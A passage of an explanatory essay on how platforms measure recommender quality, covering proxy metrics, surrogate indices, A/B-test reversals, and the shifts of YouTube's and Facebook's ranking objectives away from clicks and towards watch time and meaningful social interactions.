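| 1,000 times as many | **90%** | 70% |

Adding users reduces the chance error in both measurements, but it doesn't make clicks match the target more closely. The proxy therefore never gets above about 70%, while the direct measurement keeps improving and overtakes it at about 56 times the original number of users. So a small company and a very large one could reasonably choose different measures even if they wanted the same thing for their users.

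The weak point in this argument is the 0.6, which describes the changes that engineers have tested so far. By Goodhart's law, that figure is likely to fall once clicks decide what gets launched, and the company can't detect the fall from its click data.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 A/B tests of a real recommender system, using three short-term measures that experts thought relevant to long-term satisfaction. One measure agreed well with the long-term outcome but gave a significant result in only 6% of tests. Another gave a significant result in 37% of tests but agreed much less well. A weighted combination did better than any single measure, with $\rho$ of about 0.30 on held-out tests. By the formula above, it would get the sign right about 60% of the time. Many of the mistakes would be about changes with almost no effect, so they would do little harm.

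The best weights depend on the size of the test, with steadier measures getting more weight in small tests and measures closer to the target getting more in large ones. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) extends this to cases where a company can see its main measure, or "north star", but with too much noise to rely on it alone. In the paper's data from 15 A/B tests at Netflix, the north star was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the tested versions had a significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays.

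For a test with 5 million users per group, a typical size in this programme, clicks had 52% of the weight in the best blend of clicks and plays. Plays had no weight below about 2 million users per group and about 90% at 25 million. Even at 25 million, clicks alone were a better guide than plays alone, though the blend was better than either.

Chou's simulations also show a danger in using only the proxy. When a change had no effect on the north star, larger tests made a proxy-only rule more likely to launch it, unless the two measures matched perfectly. This is because a larger test is better at detecting a real rise in clicks, even when that rise doesn't improve the north star.

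The north star metric in this study is itself a measure of engagement, but the same method could combine clicks with survey answers if a company had measured both in enough past tests.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

A company that can't wait for a long-term outcome can try to predict it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several short-run measurements into one forecast, using two sets of data. The first comes from the experiment and includes who received the change and what they did in the short run, but not their long-term outcomes. The second comes from the company's historical records, which include both short-run behavior and long-term outcomes for people who were not in the experiment.

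The company first uses the historical records to learn how short-run behaviour predicts the later outcome. Suppose each extra day of visits in the first fortnight predicts a rise of 3 percentage points in the chance that a user is still active six months later, and each post the user hides predicts a fall of 2 points. The company then runs its A/B test and finds that the new ranking adds 0.2 days of visits and 0.1 hidden posts per user. The forecast is

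$$(3 \times 0.2) - (2 \times 0.1) = 0.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

This means managers don't have to argue over whether the extra visits matter more than the extra hidden posts, because the relative weight of each comes from the historical records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside County had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from the early results there and records from three other places. They compared the index's predictions with a naive forecast that assumed the average effect so far would last.

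| Data used | Naive forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | **6.1** |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | **6.5** |
| Actual nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the naive forecast at 18 months was nearly double the true figure. The index came close because the other records showed how much an early job usually matters later. Its chance error was also smaller than that of the nine-year measurement, because it leaves out the variation in people's later outcomes that their early results don't predict. But with only three months of data, the index was badly wrong.

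The method has also worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) built an index from more than a month of data, and the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the real effect on 18-month revenue. A policy that chose which customers to target by maximizing revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

### What the forecast has to assume

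The surrogate index needs three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that the two groups don't differ systematically, which random assignment in an A/B test ensures. Surrogacy requires that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-run measurements in the index. Comparability requires that those measurements predict the outcome the same way in the new experiment as in the historical records.

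Surrogacy fails if a new ranking slowly reduces people's trust in a way that early clicks and visits don't reflect. Athey and colleagues illustrate a different failure with adverts. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A company that then tests a clickbait advert will see more clicks and forecast more sales, though nobody has become more interested in the product. Including time spent on the seller's website in the forecast would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake tend to leave.

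The two datasets can't reveal such a failure, because neither contains both the change and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with such data. They also show that if surrogacy may fail and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. To check the index, somebody has to run a long experiment.

Hidden differences between users also make historical records misleading. Users with free evenings, for example, scroll a lot now and are likely to still be around in six months, so scrolling looks like a cause of loyalty even if it isn't. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this can inflate forecasts of long-term effects. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change raises short-term engagement but lowers retention.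 Participants in the 2026 workshop thought such reversals were rare except with a few kinds of change.

The Pandora experiment shows how large errors from historical data can be. Goli and colleagues took the 18 million listeners in the control group, who all had the usual advert settings, and tried to estimate the effect of adverts from natural differences between listeners. The experiment had shown that each extra advert per hour cut listening by 2.1%. A simple comparison gave 3.5%. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening habits, which most analysts would expect to reduce the error, raised the estimate to 6.3%. A more elaborate method based on advertisers' demand for different ages and cities gave 11.5%.

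One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears a campaign. People who listened for hours ran out of eligible adverts and so heard fewer per hour, which made it look as though hearing fewer adverts led people to listen more. The historical data also suggested that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more adverts increased them.

### Learning from past experiments

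A company can avoid much of this confounding by learning from its past experiments, where it assigned the changes at random. It might plot each experiment's short-run effect on clicks against its long-run effect on retention and fit a line. But the line will be misleading if the true effects are small, because the same users supply both measurements, which creates what statisticians call correlated measurement error. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, its clicks and retention will both look high, regardless of what the change did.

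Correlated chance errors can make a poor proxy look fairly good. In a simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects on the proxy and the target have a correlation of only 0.2, but the chance errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects therefore have a correlation of about 0.53. In the real tests they studied, the chance errors in many measures had a correlation of about 0.6 with those in the long-term outcome.

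One remedy is to split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves. The company measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other, so the same enthusiasts can't inflate both. Chou ran this check on the Netflix tests and found that it made little difference. Larger experiments also help, as do statistical corrections that estimate and remove the shared error.

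### Why companies fall back on simple measures

The workshop participants still found it hard to beat the simplest of these methods, which is to measure the outcome they care about over a shorter period. A company interested in daily visits over six months, for example, looks at daily visits this week. If the target is the average over the six months, this week's figure is already part of it.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares 63-day test results at Netflix with forecasts made from the first 14 days of the same measure. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, partly because about four in five of the tested versions had no significant effect at 63 days. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the forecasts, 79% would also have passed the longer test, and none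 was significantly harmful in that test. The forecasts identified 65% of the changes that passed the longer test.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the good changes it missed. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many, so the shorter tests are probably the better choice. But 63 days is short for a long-term measure by Pandora's standard, and the result covers only personalisation changes at one company.

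According to Sigerson and colleagues, the simple approach does badly when the outcome is rare (a holiday booking, for example), when a company can raise revenue now by annoying its customers, or when the product is new. More elaborate indices should help in these cases, but managers often distrust them. People want to know why an index moved, which may be unclear when it has dozens of inputs. Such an index can also look more certain than it is, because its margin of error covers chance variation but not the possibility that its assumptions are false. Managers who have acted on a precise forecast that proved wrong are reluctant to trust the next one.

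Participants preferred indices learned from experiments to those learned from historical records, but few companies have run enough long experiments to build one. An index with ten components needs at least ten suitable long experiments, and usually many more. The long experiments a company does have are unrepresentative, because teams stop tests early if the results are very good or very bad, and companies tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Old experiments may also be a poor guide to new kinds of change. One participant described how a team might learn that activity on day seven predicts activity on day sixty, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day sixty.

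The simple approach is much easier for some targets than for others. The short-run version of retention is this week's visits, which servers record for every user at almost no cost. The short-run version of lasting benefit is this week's survey answers, which are noisy and incomplete. These practical difficulties favour retention even at a company that would rather measure benefit.

Platforms can still measure benefit, though. Pandora kept 19% of its listeners in an experiment for 21 months to find out how many adverts they would tolerate, a question that matters for revenue. Each of the nine groups had about 1.8 million people. If a platform showed one well-being question to everyone in two groups of that size and 1% replied, it would have 18,000 answers from each group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations.

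## How does A/B testing protect the metric already in use?

Suppose the company behind Maya's feed has found a survey question it trusts, trained a model to predict the answers, and changed its ranking weights to give those predictions more influence. The new weights still have to pass an A/B test scored on the existing launch metric. If that metric is watch time, the test favors the current feed, which was designed to increase watch time. The new feed was designed for something else and will usually lose, at least in the first two weeks.

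### Why the existing feed has an advantage

Engineers have already tuned the existing feed through a great many tests. According to public figures collected by Sigerson and colleagues, Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. They also cite a 2019 finding from 13 organisations that most tests last two weeks or less. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

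The changes that stay in the product are mostly those that raised the launch metric. After years of this, the ranking weights are likely to be close to the values that maximize watch time, where any change lowers it, even one that users would welcome. But small changes lower it very little. Suppose that moving a distance $x$ towards the new weights lowers watch time by $0.5x^2$ percent and raises "worth my time" answers by $2x$ percent. The full step, $x = 1$, lowers watch time by 0.5% and raises survey answers by 2%. A fifth of the step lowers watch time by only 0.02% and raises survey answers by 0.4%. A company willing to give up a little watch time could benefit from this trade, but a company that launches only what raises watch time would reject both versions.

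The team also has more experience with the old metric. After seeing hundreds of watch time results, everyone knows whether a 0.3% rise is good, but they can't yet judge a change in a survey score that way. If the team's goal for the year is in watch time, other launches have to make up for any launch that lowers it. Pay can also depend on the metric. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics as goal posts for most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommendation system.

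The test also misses publishers' reactions. If only 1% of users get a feed that favours useful guides, publishers have little reason to write more of them.

A manager who wants to launch a change that failed its test has to weigh a predicted benefit against a measured loss. Companies can still override the metric. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies also consider costs and benefits that their metrics don't capture, and YouTube accepted a drop in clicks when it moved towards watch time in 2012.

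### A profitable change that fails its test

The old metric can block a change even when the change would eventually raise that same metric. Imagine that a video site starts showing fewer sensational videos. Some viewers miss them and watch less. Over the following months, people find more videos they are glad to have seen, and they come back more often. Suppose the effect on watch time after $t$ weeks, in percent, is

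$$E(t) = 0.5 - 1.5e^{-t/8}$$

The permanent gain is 0.5%. The temporary loss starts at 1.5% and halves about every five and a half weeks.

| Weeks since the change | Effect on watch time at that point | Average effect since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.67% | −0.83% |
| 4 | −0.41% | −0.68% |
| 9 | +0.01% | −0.40% |
| 13 | +0.20% | −0.24% |
| 26 | +0.44% | +0.06% |
| 52 | +0.50% | +0.27% |

A two-week test shows a clear loss in watch time, so the company rejects a change that would eventually have increased it. Adding more users wouldn't help, because a larger test would only measure the early loss more precisely. Even a three-month test could mislead. Although people are watching more than before by week 13, the average effect over the whole test is still negative. The site doesn't make up all the lost watch time until about week 23.

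The company also never finds out about the mistake, because it switches the change off after two weeks and nobody sees the result for week 13. The next team to propose something similar will find a failed test on record.

### Cases in which the early result misled

YouTube has described much the same pattern after it lowered the ranking score of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. This is a company's own account of a success, and it omits the size of the eventual gain.

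Facebook ran a similar experiment in the other direction, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula. Switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and "ad farms" (sites built mainly to show adverts) had the biggest effects. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and were viewing about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. A one-month test of adding the same quality terms would therefore probably have shown a small loss. The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

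In another Facebook test, which ran for more than a year, the company stopped sending some users irrelevant notifications. According to Sigerson and colleagues, their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. One plausible reason is that people pay more attention to notifications when fewer are pointless.

Early results can also make a bad change look good. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test by the advertising company Perion of display adverts on a search home page, with about 98,000 users in each group. After 14 days, revenue per user was up 2.2%, so the company declared the adverts a success and its developers began building them into the site. The analysts kept following the same users, and the gain shrank to 0.8% by day 28, then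 became a loss of 1.0% by day 60 and 2.0% by day 90. People had clicked on the new adverts at first, but more of them then stopped using the site.

The most detailed evidence comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In early 2011, researchers deliberately gave some users worse search results for 47 days by going back to an older ranking system. The experiment had 2.2 million users in two groups of about equal size. Someone who searched for "yahoo email", for example, got Yahoo's home page first, followed by two loosely related articles.

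In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) found that when people were given worse search results, sessions per user rose for the first three days and then gradually fell. (A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity.) The researchers had expected an immediate fall, but the decline in sessions became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. Over the whole experiment, people with the worse results used the search engine on 0.3% fewer days. The effect was much larger among people who had run into one of the badly affected searches. Their daily sessions fell by about 5% within a few days and later by as much as 20%.

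A three-day test that relied on sessions would have produced the wrong result, but a two-week test would have been just about long enough. Other metrics were correct on the first day. People made over 2% more searches per session because they had to rephrase their queries, and fewer of their searches ended with a click on a page where they stayed for more than 30 seconds. In this case, the choice of metric mattered more than the length of the test.

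Extra searches show that something has changed, but a company could easily mistake them for success. A bug in a Bing test once gave users very poor results. Searches per user went up by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts looked better next to bad results. Bing's leaders judged its progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

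Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the number of searches into parts:

$$\text{searches per month} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{session}}$$

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its launch metric because the design of an A/B test fixes the number of users, and searches per session should fall when people find what they need quickly, provided they haven't given up. Bing was able to replace its old, bad launch metric partly because that metric had favoured an obviously broken product. The new metric also suited Microsoft commercially, since people who come back make more searches.

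### How rare reversals are

These cases may not be typical. Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that reversals were rare and that the published literature probably overstates them, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. Google has found that the short-run effect usually has the same sign as the long-run effect. In a Pinterest test, notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and still by 2.5% later.

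Kohavi and colleagues looked for Microsoft experiments in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. They also explain why engineers so often think they see a reversal coming. One of their graphs compares two groups that had the same product. The measured difference between them starts well below zero and climbs for four days, as if users were learning to like a new feature. Early results are so noisy that, for a change with no effect, the first day's figure has a 67% chance of falling outside the margin of error that the test will have after three weeks. As more data arrives, the average drifts back towards zero.

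A strong argument for short tests is that teams want their ideas to succeed, and "users need time to get used to it" is a convenient explanation for any bad result. If a company waited three months whenever a team said so, it would spend much of its time testing bad features on its users.

Some changes that reduce engagement in a short test keep reducing it afterwards. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, time spent was 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram. The share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and by 20% on Instagram, probably in part because the normal feeds demoted such content. Rejecting this change after a two-week test would have been the right decision for both engagement and this measure of quality.

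Larger collections of tests also support the practitioners. At Perion, a standard 14-day test identified the version that was ahead after 60 days in 112 of 123 experiments, or 91%. Some of the 11 failures were reversals, and in others the short test missed a real improvement. A method that projected each group's trend forward was correct in 119 of the experiments. The 95% agreement at Netflix between two-week forecasts and two-month results also supports the practitioners.

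### What this evidence leaves out

Kohavi and colleagues advise against continuing tests that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks. That makes sense for an individual test, but a company that follows this advice will stop the video site's change before anyone can see it recover. Platforms therefore have less long-run data on early losses than on early gains, so Microsoft's record is good evidence that early gains tend to last, but weaker evidence that early losses do.

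A two-month follow-up can also be too short. Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts with the average daily result over 63 days. In the invented example, the average effect after nine weeks is still −0.40%, so by this measure the early and late results would agree. Facebook's reversals took a year or more to become clear.

Reversals also seem to be concentrated in certain kinds of change. The workshop participants named changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. A low overall rate can hide a high rate in one of these groups. Suppose a platform runs 1,000 tests, of which 50 change how the feed treats quality. If 10 of those 50 results reverse and only 5 of the other 950 do, the overall rate is 1.5%, but the rate for quality changes is 20%. Replacing an engagement objective with a measure of quality is this kind of change, so the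 overall rate is a poor guide to how reliable a short test of it would be.

But platforms do launch quality changes. Participants in the workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues generally believed that many quality measures significantly increase long-term retention, and most platforms give them substantial weight in ranking. Some companies have evidently learned not to reject such changes because of two weeks of poor results.

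Most of these comparisons use the same kind of measure over a short period and a long one, so they can't show whether the measure matches the target. Suppose a change to Maya's feed makes her open the app more often in week two and even more often in month six, but she comes to regret the time she spends on it. The change would look like an improvement in both the short and the long test. Longer tests capture delayed effects, but they still don't measure what the launch metric leaves out.

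Proxies can persist because companies measure the effects of changes poorly or because they are unwilling to lose engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time eventually rose, so rejecting the change would have harmed the company as well as its viewers. A company that rejects such a change has a measurement problem and a financial reason to fix it. If a change helps users but permanently lowers engagement, a better test will only make the company more certain of the loss, and whether it launches the change depends on how much engagement it is willing to lose.

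Outsiders may find it hard to tell these situations apart. Tech Policy Press' *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* argues that public documents show Meta often resisting protective changes that affect short-term engagement, and suggests this may explain why Facebook stopped growing in the United States. If that is right, Meta misjudged its own interests in resisting some of these changes. But growth can stall for many other reasons, and only a long experiment could separate the possible causes.

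### Guardrails, holdouts and new launch metrics

Companies most commonly use guardrail metrics to avoid basing launch decisions on the launch metric alone. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of lessons from Microsoft's experiments, describes guardrails as metrics that don't clearly indicate a feature's success but that the company doesn't want to harm significantly. At Bing and the news site MSN, one guardrail is page load time. A change that raises the launch metric but makes pages load much more slowly doesn't launch.

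Companies can also combine competing measures in one criterion. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on A/B testing, warn that a team judged on revenue alone could overload a site with adverts. Bing therefore weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures of users' experience.

A guardrail works well for something servers can measure precisely, such as loading time, but badly for a noisy survey. Suppose a company adds a well-being question as a guardrail and gets 6,400 answers from each group. If a change lowers well-being by 0.01 standard deviations, the test has only about an 8% chance of finding a significant fall. Ten such changes would lower well-being by 0.1 standard deviations in total, if their effects add up, and the company would probably launch nine of them. Each time, it would see "no significant harm",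 which is easy to misread as evidence of no harm.

Making the old metric a guardrail may not reduce its influence much either. If the video site adopts a survey score as its launch metric but keeps watch time as a guardrail, the change in the table still fails, because the 0.67% fall will be statistically significant in a large test. The site would have to decide in advance how much watch time it is prepared to lose, and for how long. If it allowed a 1% loss over the first month, the change would pass.

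Long holdouts deal with delay more directly. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that even a few such tests are very valuable, because they show whether a company's short-run measures, including any surrogate index, predict later outcomes. They can also settle arguments about a particular change. For example, YouTube could defend its demotion of tabloid-style videos because it still had a comparison group after three months.

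Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer, as a holdout does, hardly narrows the margin of error for sessions per user. Some people visit far more often than others, and over a month these differences grow about as fast as the data accumulates. A longer test shows whether the effect has changed, but measuring it more precisely takes more users per day. Many holdouts also cover a series of changes that teams keep revising, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

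An A/B test also requires giving some users the worse product. In Facebook's test, the users without quality terms presumably saw more clickbait for two years. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a related practice of exempting a small share of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement, as a baseline for judging the company's moderation. The harm can also outlast the test. Three months after a Bing bug gave some users a very bad experience, their number of visits had not fully recovered.

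A company can also replace its launch metric. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) explains how researchers at Netflix argued for a new one. They took 123 past A/B tests that resembled the tests they expected to run in future, and estimated how different launch rules would have affected the company's main measure of success.

Suppose a team tested three changes whose true effects on the main measure were +2, −1 and +3. Using the old launch metric, the team would have launched the first two, for a total effect of +1. Using the new one, it would have launched the first and third, for a total of +5. In practice nobody knows the true effects, so the researchers choose changes with one part of the data and score them with another. That way, a change chosen because of a lucky result isn't also scored on that result.

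The new metric did better, Netflix adopted it, and by the time of the paper the company had calculated it for 257 tests. So a company can replace a launch metric it has used for years with a better one. But the Netflix researchers didn't have to persuade anyone to adopt a new goal, because they judged both metrics by how well they served a goal the company already had. To make the same case for a metric based on lasting benefit, a company would need past tests in which it had asked users about benefit, and managers who had agreed beforehand to treat the answers as the goal.

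## What happened when YouTube and Facebook changed their objectives?

Netflix's researchers replaced a launch metric but kept the goal behind it. YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018 changed the goal itself, and each accepted a fall in a metric it had spent years raising. The new goals were still forms of engagement, though, and both companies later had to correct for what those goals rewarded.

### YouTube stops maximising clicks

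When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, the team's priority was video views. Engineers had set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views had shot up. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then found that many people were hopping from video to video without finishing any. Someone searching for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and get a video of a man in his living room talking about the punch.

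Suppose that person tries five such videos for 15 seconds each and gives up. YouTube would count five views and 75 seconds of watch time. If the first result had been the real footage, YouTube might have counted one view and six minutes of watch time, so the failed search scores higher in a system that maximises views.

In September 2011, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that, "all other things being equal", the goal should be to increase watch time. It took him six months to win the argument, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay based on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20%.

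Goodrow later told Business Insider, "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" He had his own doubts until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. YouTube made many other changes over that year, so the increase can't all be attributed to the new ranking.

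Some video makers lost their income. One phoned Goodrow to say he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow felt bad for him but thought he made misleading videos, which the change was meant to discourage.

In *YouTube Now*, a blog post explaining YouTube's reasons to video makers, Meyerson wrote that the system now favoured videos that led viewers to spend more time watching over a whole visit, including on the videos they watched next. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and more viewing could also earn its partners more money. Some video makers were already trying to exploit the new measure, either by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them or by lengthening them to collect more minutes. Meyerson warned that neither trick would reliably work.

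YouTube's decision gives the measurement explanation some support, because the company found a better measure and adopted it despite an alarming loss of views. But commercial interest may also explain the decision, since Goodrow expected watch time to be better for advertising. Longer videos leave more room for adverts, and people who stay longer see more of them. Many of the views YouTube gave up lasted only a few seconds and were worth little to advertisers.

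### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, YouTube's technical leader, Shishir Mehrotra, announced a goal of one billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. The company divided this into quarterly targets for different teams. When Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, YouTube was about a third of the way there. MediaPost's *How YouTube's Big Goal Backfired* quotes her as recalling that she thought "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people". YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

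Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside the company said its focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The essay on Doerr's book also blames the watch-time goal for drawing viewers into far-right politics. Its evidence is mostly individual stories, such as that of a Brazilian teenager who started with guitar lessons, and these can't show how common the pattern was. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, cite later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The recommender may still have contributed, but watch time was not the only possible cause.

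### From time watched to time valued

Goodrow eventually argued against watch time himself, in YouTube's 2021 account of its recommender. He wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. This is the conflict between the impulsive and reflective sides in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

YouTube responded with a measure called "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos that get four or five. If someone watches a 20-minute tutorial and rates it five, then watches 40 minutes of celebrity gossip and rates it three, watch time is 60 minutes but valued watch time is only 20. Like other platforms, YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would rate videos. It checks the predictions against some survey ratings kept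 out of the training data.

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the recommender had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. That was also the last year of the billion-hours goal, so YouTube may for a time have ranked videos for satisfaction while still working toward a company-wide target for hours watched.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system for a large video platform that has to balance competing objectives. One model predicts both engagement behaviours, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction behaviours, such as likes and ratings. The system also corrects for position, because people often click on the top video because it is at the top. A model trained on uncorrected clicks would partly learn to reproduce earlier rankings.

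Changing the company's goals took longer. In the roughly two years before April 2019, YouTube introduced two new internal metrics, according to Bergen and Shaw's sources. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. Both already influenced search results, adverts and payments to video makers, but YouTube was still deciding how to define quality. It would not say whether it had abandoned ordinary watch time.

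Viewers' ratings could not settle that definition. Loyal fans rate their favourite stars highly whatever they upload. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed to Red Ice TV, a political channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also organise to dislike a video, as they did with YouTube's own review of 2018 in protest at company policy.

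Goodrow accepted that someone might be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore pays people to assess how accurate and potentially harmful videos are, and trains software to copy their judgements. Since 2019 it has demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, this led to a 70% drop in the time people spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube's target evidently includes something besides viewers' satisfaction, and the company pursues it by overriding the satisfaction score.

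Goodrow argued that this was also good business, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos. He said that demoting tabloid-style videos eventually increased watch time by 0.5%. YouTube expected to benefit when it acted on quality in these examples, so they don't show what it would do if a better measure of value permanently reduced viewing.

YouTube still uses the older signals. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that click-through rate and watch time remained important, and that surveys helped the system account for how viewers "feel", as YouTube's Todd Beaupré put it. A YouTube information sheet lists appeal, engagement and satisfaction as separate signals of how well a video performs.

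### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. At the end of the month, he told investors that changes made in the previous quarter, mainly showing fewer viral videos, had already reduced time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

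Facebook then had to turn "meaningful" into something a computer could calculate. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* uses the term "operationalise" for turning an abstract idea into a repeatable measurement. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021 show how Facebook did it.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
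| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the two people were connected, for example as friends or as strangers.

If we apply this large weight on comments to the predictions for Maya, count every comment as significant and give a like one point, the argument about the councillor scores 3.70, her cousin's photo 1.50 and the guide to insulation grants 0.38. The argument scores about two and a half times as much as the photo, up from 1.4 times when a comment was worth five points, although Maya is much more likely to say that the photo was worth her time.

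The Journal also reported a commercial motive. Comments and other interactions had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company therefore gave up some viewing time, which advertisers pay for, to protect the conversations it thought kept people coming back. YouTube had similarly given up views for watch time in 2012.

Facebook compared users who had the new ranking with a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of people choosing the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. That would be a rise from 200 people in every 1,000 to 201, for example. The survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, though it could easily have missed a very small one.

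Another internal analysis, from 2019, found effects that were not significant or barely significant, even with large samples, on how satisfied people were with the feed, how relevant they found it, and whether it showed them people who were important to them. The last of these was close to what Zuckerberg had promised, so the result is disappointing even if one never expected a ranking formula to improve well-being.

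### Angry posts and the weights behind them

Comments don't reliably indicate a meaningful conversation, because people comment to insult strangers as well as to congratulate friends. Zuckerberg wrote later in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

According to the Journal, Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties also told Facebook staff that the new ranking had pushed them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, said that many publishers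 reported publishing things they weren't proud of because of Facebook's incentives.

Parties and publishers have reasons to blame Facebook for their own decisions, and Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing long before it existed. But the company's experiments could not have measured whether publishers posted angrier content in response to its change, because those posts reach the holdout group too.

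The Washington Post reported in October 2021 on how Facebook had changed the weight it gave the angry reaction. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. An employee warned early on that this might favour controversial posts and invite abuse. In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to four likes. The next year, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions again in early 2020, to one and a half likes, and set the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September.

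After Facebook removed the angry reaction's weight, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook could measure the harm and had known for at least a year that the reaction was a bad signal, and keeping the weight produced no extra activity, so neither difficulty measuring the harm nor a gain in activity explains the delay very well. Staff may have feared that activity would fall, or may not have made the test a priority.

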